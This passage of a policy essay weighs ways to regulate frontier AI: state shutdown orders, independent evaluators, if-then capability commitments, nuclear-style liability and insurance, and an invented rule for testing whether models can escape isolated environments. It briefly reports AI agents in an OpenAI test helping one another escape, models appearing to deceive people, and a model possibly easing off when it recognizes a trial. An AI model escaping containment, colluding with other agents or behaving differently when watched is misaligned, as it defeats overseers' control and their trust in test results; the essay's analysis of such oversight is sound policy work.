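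An order would take effect at once and stay in force while the company challenged it, unless a court suspended it. After every order, the emergency services office would investigate what happened and update its safety guidance. Real emergencies would produce some evidence about whether shutdowns work, if officials published what they found.

A mistaken order to stop a model could be very expensive. If a company earns $100 million a day from a model and officials wrongly stop it for ten days, the company loses $1 billion, the amount of damage that state law counts as a catastrophe. Its customers lose too. If lost revenue is the only cost, stopping the model for a day to prevent a $1 billion attack is worthwhile when the chance of the attack is above 10%. Pausing one training run would cost much less, which is a good argument for the rule requiring the least restrictive measure.

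Court review limits how long a mistake can last, but it does not cover the losses the mistake causes. Compensation would cover them, and it would make officials think harder about weak cases. It might also make them hesitate in a real emergency, when they have hours to decide and the bill could run to billions.

The proposal may also give companies a reason not to report dangers. A developer that reports an imminent danger risks an order that could cost it $100 million a day, while failing to report costs at most $1 million per violation under SB 53. The report partly addresses this by having auditors give regulators unredacted findings and protecting more whistleblowers. Larger fines for hiding an imminent danger would also help.

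The report concedes that it is hard to disable models already running on servers outside the developer's control. The AI Alliance made the same point about SB 1047. For models that anyone can download, a safeguard has to work before the model is released. The report also describes a complete shutdown as a last resort.

Timing could also cause trouble. The state does not have to publish its criteria for IVOs until May 2027, so if a law required IVOs to check shutdown plans from January, none would be available to do it. Legislators could start with drills that state officials observe and add the IVOs later.

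All of this needs new legislation because California officials have no such power today. Legislators could introduce bills from 7 December. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that Newsom's successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to act quickly when he takes office in January. Becerra wants "real shutdown authority", but he has not said how a company would prove that its shutdown works.

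### Anthropic's framework and the White House accord

Anthropic has proposed binding national rules that would take effect much faster than California's abandoned audit duty. In 2024 the company thought that governments and developers should first build a trial version of outside testing to learn what worked. By June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, thought the danger was too serious to wait. He argued that the government should treat AI models like aircraft, and block or reverse the release of any that failed to meet high safety standards. Outside experts would have to test the most powerful models for four dangers: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and the automation of AI research.

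The company published a regulatory framework alongside his essay. Developers would have to engage an independent evaluator within six months of the law's enactment. The evaluator would have access to the developer's full risk report and most capable models, then publish a review explaining any disagreements with the report. The evaluator could not reveal trade secrets, but would otherwise be mostly free to criticize the developer. Those terms are much better than the ones OpenAI set for the outside investigation of the July breach.

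Six months is very little time for an evaluation industry that business groups say barely exists, which is presumably why Anthropic also wants public money and other support for new evaluators. Combining a short deadline with that support is more realistic than setting a distant deadline alone. But if only a few organizations can do the work, a queue could form like the one that delayed the railroads' safety plans. Starting with the two or three largest developers would shorten the queue.

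Two members of Congress, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, published a draft federal law in the same month. It would create a national center to license IVOs and require every large frontier developer to hire an IVO twice a year. The IVO would judge whether the developer's framework was adequate as well as whether the developer followed it. That comes closer to assessing whether the safeguards work than the Illinois audit does, though the IVO would still need evidence to base its judgment on.

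The federal government has so far preferred voluntary commitments to legal requirements. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which nobody can enforce in court. According to the Associated Press and Forbes, the accord calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board.

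| | California's November report | Anthropic and Amodei | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Binding if enacted | Binding if enacted | Voluntary |
| Who checks developers | IVOs licensed by the state | Independent evaluators | An outside auditor |
| Power to stop a model | Emergency order by the state | Government could block or reverse a release | None |

A company that signs a voluntary accord needs no guarantee, because it can stop complying when a measure proves useless or expensive, or even when the measure is working but inconvenient. The accord may still produce useful evidence if the signatories publish what their auditors find, but it cannot force them to.

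## Whether the older responses suit AI

Guarantees, cost-sharing and phased deadlines come mostly from industries where equipment lasts for decades and regulators have some idea how bad an accident could be. Neither is true of AI. People who agree that developers should take precautions still disagree about how fast to require them, who should pay, who should bear the loss from a catastrophe and whether legal protection would make anyone safer.

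### Deadlines that depend on capability

American railroads took twelve years to install train control. Even a five-year phase-in may be too slow for AI. If a developer releases a new leading model every six months, it will release ten in that time, and a safeguard tested on the first may be useless on the last. However, *Trust but Verify*, which Ziosi co-wrote, warns that acting too early can entrench policies that don't work.

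One answer is to tie the duty to what a model can do instead of to a date. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, explains it in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). A developer promises to have certain safeguards in place if a model has a certain dangerous capability, and to delay the model's release or even its development if the safeguards aren't ready. People who think the danger is close and people who doubt it will ever come can both accept this, because the doubters expect to pay for little more than testing.

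Karnofsky's main example is a model that could advise a novice on making a chemical or biological weapon. The duty would begin when the model gave someone with a college education, six months and perhaps $50,000 a substantial chance of success, such as more than 10%. The developer could then offer the model only in ways that a determined user could not exploit. It would also have to store the model so securely that terrorists would be very unlikely to steal it, or not keep it at all.

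Nobody can test for that capability directly, because the ideal experiment would have novices make and release a weapon. Developers mostly test models on easier tasks, such as answering questions about biology. A model that does badly on these is probably far from dangerous, but one that does well may or may not be. Karnofsky suggests a buffer, so that safeguards become due when a model gets close to the threshold. A wider buffer reduces the risk that a model becomes dangerous before safeguards are due, but it makes developers pay for safeguards they don't yet need.

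A threshold determines only when a safeguard is due, so someone still has to check that the safeguard works. Karnofsky proposes that testers try to get dangerous help from the model and approve the safeguards only if they can't get it.

*Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (Karnofsky, 2024) defends adopting such practices early and improving them through experience, as companies do with their products. Karnofsky thought governments might be able to base rules on tested commitments in about two years, or late 2026. That looks optimistic, since auditors still have no common standard.

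### What became of the companies' promises

By 2024 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published policies of this kind. Anthropic promised to pause development if its safeguards were not ready. It dropped that pledge in February 2026 and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

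Karnofsky had suggested a similar escape clause, which would free a company from its promise if a less careful rival was close to building a more capable model. The clause is reasonable for one company acting alone. But if several companies are at a similar stage and each uses its rivals as an excuse, none of them has to pause.

OpenAI's 2024 policy allowed it to release a model only if the danger remaining after safeguards was "medium" or lower. In September 2026 it announced that Astra had reached "Critical" for hacking, and two days later it began to release the model, with its full hacking ability restricted to a small group of testers. This would not necessarily have broken the 2024 policy, because the safeguards might have reduced the danger enough, but OpenAI itself would have decided whether they had. Still, the threshold had led the company to hold back Astra projects in August.

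*Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, makes a harsher criticism. It argues that if someone had set thresholds for a pause in 2020, models would already have crossed or nearly crossed them, for example by appearing to deceive people. It calls for companies to pause now. But people in 2020 might have set the thresholds in the wrong place, and Karnofsky expected that early commitments might look ill-conceived after a year or two.

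A regulator could learn whether thresholds work better than fixed deadlines by recording three dates for each leading model: when it crossed a threshold, when its safeguards passed an outside test and when the company started using it. If the safeguards regularly passed before the company started using the model, the thresholds would be working. Companies are unlikely to publish a complete record of these dates unless the law requires it, particularly for models they use only internally.

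### Who needs the money

The outside investigation of the Hugging Face breach used $400,000 of computing, about 0.01% of OpenAI's 2024 revenue. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) puts that revenue at $3.7 billion, and it has grown a great deal since. Even if a thorough audit cost ten times as much as the computing, it would take only 0.8% of the revenue of a developer at California's $500 million threshold.

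Large developers don't need help to pay for audits. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, cites an estimate that OpenAI spent over $5 billion on research and development in 2024. He argues that developers neglect research on catastrophic risks because it is expensive at the start and its results help their rivals, while competition for customers rewards other work. A subsidy for this research makes sense only if the developer has to share the results with everyone.

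Trout also points out that one company's disaster would damage the whole industry's reputation, much as the Three Mile Island accident damaged the nuclear industry's. Developers therefore share an interest in preventing accidents, which is a better argument for making them pay for joint research than for charging taxpayers.

Smaller companies have a stronger claim to help. Trout puts Cohere's annual revenue in mid-2025 at about $100 million and Mistral's at about $30 million. An audit costing, say, $2 million would take 2% of Cohere's revenue and nearly 7% of Mistral's. But Illinois's audit requirement exempts companies that small, so they would need a subsidy only if a law required them to be audited.

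Better cost figures would settle much of this argument. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2026) lists what auditors must report under the Illinois law. The list includes their methods and the people involved, but not their fees. If auditors also had to report their fees and hours, legislators could soon see whether audits cost much less for small companies and whether the price was keeping anyone from hiring a good auditor.

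### The nuclear model

A guarantee against catastrophe can protect a company from ruin, or it can assure victims that someone will pay them. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which limits the liability of American nuclear power companies, tries to do both. Private companies had been reluctant to invest in reactors, partly because an accident could have bankrupted them. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) describes how the scheme would pay for an accident today:

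| Layer | Who pays | Most it can pay |
|---|---|---|
| First | The private insurer of the site | $500 million |
| Second | Owners of all 95 covered reactors, up to $158 million for each | $15.0 billion |
| Surcharge | The same owners, up to 5% more | About $0.75 billion |
| Anything above about $16.3 billion | Congress decides | No amount set |

After a severe release of radiation, the reactor's owner must give up most of its legal defenses, so victims can claim compensation without a long dispute over whether the owner was careless. Owners pay nothing toward the second layer until there is an accident, and then at most $24.7 million a year for each reactor, so collecting the full amount would take nearly seven years. Every owner would have to pay for an accident at another company's reactor, which gives each a reason to want the others to be careful.

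The scheme worked well after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, insurers had cover ready by the time the governor advised some families to leave, and they gave evacuated families money for living expenses. They eventually paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs. No accident has reached the second layer, so nobody knows how well the scheme would handle a very large one.

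*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) points out that a cap on liability does not limit the harm. The 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan involved three reactors and caused more than $90 billion of damage to the public. Liability for a similar American accident would be limited to $47.8 billion, leaving at least $42 billion uncovered. Congress would decide whether to cover the rest, and the law doesn't specify where the money would come from. Critics call the limit a subsidy because the industry pays less for insurance than its risks would justify.

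An AI catastrophe could be much larger. Karnofsky cites an estimate that the Covid-19 pandemic had cost the world $13.8 trillion in output by 2024. If someone used AI to start a pandemic that bad, a fund the size of Price-Anderson's would cover about 0.1% of the loss. According to Trout, all American property and casualty insurers together have about $1.1 trillion to absorb losses, less than a tenth of that loss. A government could borrow more, but no payment would make up for millions of deaths. So a state or an insurer can guarantee a sum of money after a catastrophe, but not full compensation.

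### Why insurers are excluding AI

Some insurers are trying to avoid much smaller AI losses. New standard forms that took effect in January 2026 let them exclude harm caused by generative AI from general liability policies, which cover businesses for injuries and damage to others, according to the National Law Review's *The New AI Coverage Fight*. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* reports that insurers had filed 2,369 such exclusions across 49 states by mid-2026.

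A filing does not show how many policies contain the exclusion. Futurism's *Insurance Companies Are Terrified to Cover AI* reports that AIG was among the companies seeking permission for exclusions but had no plans to use them at the time.

Insurers worry most about many claims arriving at once. An executive at the broker Aon said the industry could absorb a single loss of $400 million, but not 10,000 claims caused by the same AI provider's mistake, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026). Ordinary insurance works because most customers don't have an accident in the same year, but if thousands of businesses use one model, a single fault can affect them all.

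Other insurers see a new market. Many cyber-insurance policies now cover AI explicitly, though a $5 million policy might pay only $500,000 for an AI claim. Munich Re offers up to $50 million for errors by AI models, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. The chief executive of Testudo, an AI insurer, said large developers were willing to buy billions of dollars of cover, but that it "just doesn’t exist on planet Earth". Anthropic warned investors that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic incident, according to the National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*.

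### Proposals to copy the nuclear scheme

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes that developers alone be liable for AI catastrophes, even if they were careful, but only up to a limit. They would have to carry insurance for this liability. The rule would also cover near misses, which happen more often than catastrophes and so give insurers more to learn from. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* recommends that Congress prepare a layered federal guarantee, but that a national database of AI incidents come first. A proposal in Lawfare would make leading developers jointly pay for catastrophic damage that one of them could not cover.

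These plans would be harder to run than Price-Anderson. To match its second layer, ten developers would have to promise $1.5 billion each. The largest could probably afford this, but if customers abandoned AI after a disaster, several might be unable to pay the victims. Reactor owners face some of this risk too, but the cost is spread across more reactors.

*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) points out that it is also harder to agree on what counts as an AI accident. Instruments can detect a release of radiation, but if a terrorist used a chatbot, lawyers could argue for years about whether the attack would have succeeded without it. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes catastrophe bonds, whose buyers lose money if a specified disaster happens. These bonds would attract new money but would still need a clear definition of the disaster.

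Trout has suggested elsewhere that the government insure the largest risks, charge riskier developers more, and spend the money on safety. But by his own account, governments are bad at matching charges to risk. The federal schemes for nuclear accidents and terrorism charge everyone roughly the same rate, which doesn't reward careful companies. He cites evidence that the terrorism scheme made insurers less careful than similar schemes abroad did.

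An incident database would help insurers price common losses, such as an agent deleting a customer's files. It would help much less with catastrophes, which may never have happened. Any price for catastrophe cover would depend on expert judgment, and insurers who disagreed with the experts could stay out of the market.

### Safety or a certificate

A safe harbour protects a firm from liability if it has followed a stated practice. This gives firms a reason to adopt practices that work, but it gives the same protection to a firm that completes the paperwork for a practice that doesn't work.

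In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark propose that governments require developers to buy oversight from licensed private regulators, which could be companies or nonprofits. In an earlier version, *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), these regulators could compete on price and efficiency, but not on how far they met public goals, which the government would set and enforce. This competition should encourage better methods of oversight. The main objection is that developers would prefer an undemanding regulator, and a government that cannot measure safety would struggle to tell an efficient regulator from a lax one.

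In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Dean Ball also proposes licensing private bodies, and would protect the developers they certify from some liability. The main objection, also made to the first version of California's SB 813, is that victims would bear the loss when a certificate was wrong. Ball recognizes that many of the experts these bodies need would also come from the companies they oversee. He suggests making staff sell their shares in AI companies and limiting how many can come from the industry. Such experts are hard to keep separate from the industry. For example, Clark co-founded Anthropic, and Ball has since joined OpenAI.

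Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, objects to letting developers choose who certifies them. He would instead require them to buy liability insurance, because an insurer that overlooks a danger has to pay for the resulting harm. The main objection to this proposal is that an insurer loses at most the amount it has promised to cover, and nobody yet sells enough cover for a catastrophe.

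Whether a developer installs a safeguard can depend on how much of the harm its insurance covers. In an invented example, a safeguard costs a developer $5 million a year and prevents an average of $20 million a year in harm to other people. If a certificate blocks every claim and does not require the safeguard, the developer saves nothing by installing it. If the developer is liable for all the harm and can pay, it saves $20 million. If its insurer covers only a fifth of the harm and the developer could not pay the rest, the insurer would cut the premium by at most $4 million. That is less than the safeguard costs, so the developer would still refuse it. The insurer could make the safeguard a condition of cover, but would lose money if it had to compensate the developer for the full $5 million.

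Insurers may also compete for customers by scrutinizing them less. To avoid this, Trout (2025) proposes that a few large developers share one specialized insurer, ideally owned by its customers, that covers only catastrophic risks. He would not let a developer meet the insurance requirement through its own insurance company. A shared insurer would have a reason to study AI accidents closely, but if its customers owned it, it would be responsible for disciplining its own owners.

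Trout also doubts that a large financial cost is enough to change behavior. He thinks the heads of OpenAI and xAI would not act much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents. If he is right, an insurer's power to inspect a company and refuse cover matters more than the money.

The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), a model bill from a group that campaigns on AI risk, takes the opposite approach to a safe harbour. Developers would be strictly liable for catastrophic harm, so they would have to pay even if they had been careful. A certificate would then be useful only if it helped to prevent the harm. But when a company cannot pay for all the harm, strict liability has the weakness Shavell identified.

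Governments could test private checkers before deciding how much legal protection their certificates should give developers. They could plant known faults in a practice system and ask auditors, private regulators and insurers' inspectors to find them. If the best checker found 18 of 20 faults and the worst found 5, their certificates should not carry the same legal weight. Later, governments could compare incidents at certified and uncertified developers, but cautious companies may be more likely to seek certificates, so any difference might partly reflect their caution rather than the effect of certification.

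### Illustration: an invented rule for isolating models under test

This hypothetical rule combines several of the methods. It applies when a developer tests a model with its usual safeguards off and the model solves an agreed share of hacking tasks.

| Part | Terms |
|---|---|
| Trial | For six months, an outside team has AI agents try to escape from each developer's test environment and reach a harmless target |
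| Pass mark, published in advance | No escapes in 300 attempts, and staff stop at least 19 of 20 planted escapes within 30 minutes |
| After the trial | Developers may run these tests only in an environment that has passed |
| Protection | No fine for a later escape if the developer kept its controls on, acted on every alert, reported the escape within 48 hours and shared its records; victims can still claim |
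| Payment | Developers pay into a fund, which pays the testers the same fee whatever the result |
| Expiry | The rule ends after two years unless legislators renew it, but a developer that withholds its results stays bound |

If 1% of escape attempts succeed, an environment has about a 5% chance of passing the escape test (0.99^300). If 0.1% succeed, it has about a 74% chance, so about one in four environments this good will fail. Developers should therefore be able to try again. But a second try raises the weaker environment's chance of passing to nearly 10%, so developers should have to fix something before retrying and publish every result.

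Passing the escape test alone would not be enough. About 1,200 agents communicated in OpenAI's July test. With that many agents and an escape rate of 0.1%, about one would still get out on average, so staff also have to stop planted escapes quickly.

The protection is meant for honest failures, such as an escape through a flaw nobody knew about. OpenAI would probably not have qualified in July, because it had kept testing despite clear warnings. Developers would still have to compensate victims, so they would still have a reason to exceed the required standard.

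The rule could fail in several ways. The calculations assume that attempts are independent, but OpenAI's agents helped one another, and testing 300 agents separately would provide little evidence of how a large group might escape. A model might recognize the trial and not try as hard to escape. A developer that had passed might also run more dangerous tests because it trusted its environment, as the brake rule would have let oil trains with electronic brakes go faster.

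The expiry date could also lead legislators to let a useful rule lapse. If nobody reported an escape for two years, they would not know whether the environments had worked or some escapes had gone unnoticed. Planted escapes would help by showing how often staff notice them, but escapes by a new route may be harder to spot.

The hardest problem arises when a more capable model arrives. The rule could require a new trial for each one, but the first trial would have to take place in an environment that only weaker models had tried to escape. Developers could reduce the danger by cutting that environment off from every outside network, but this would make the test less realistic. If the model then failed to escape, developers still would not know whether the ordinary test environment, with its network connections, could hold it.
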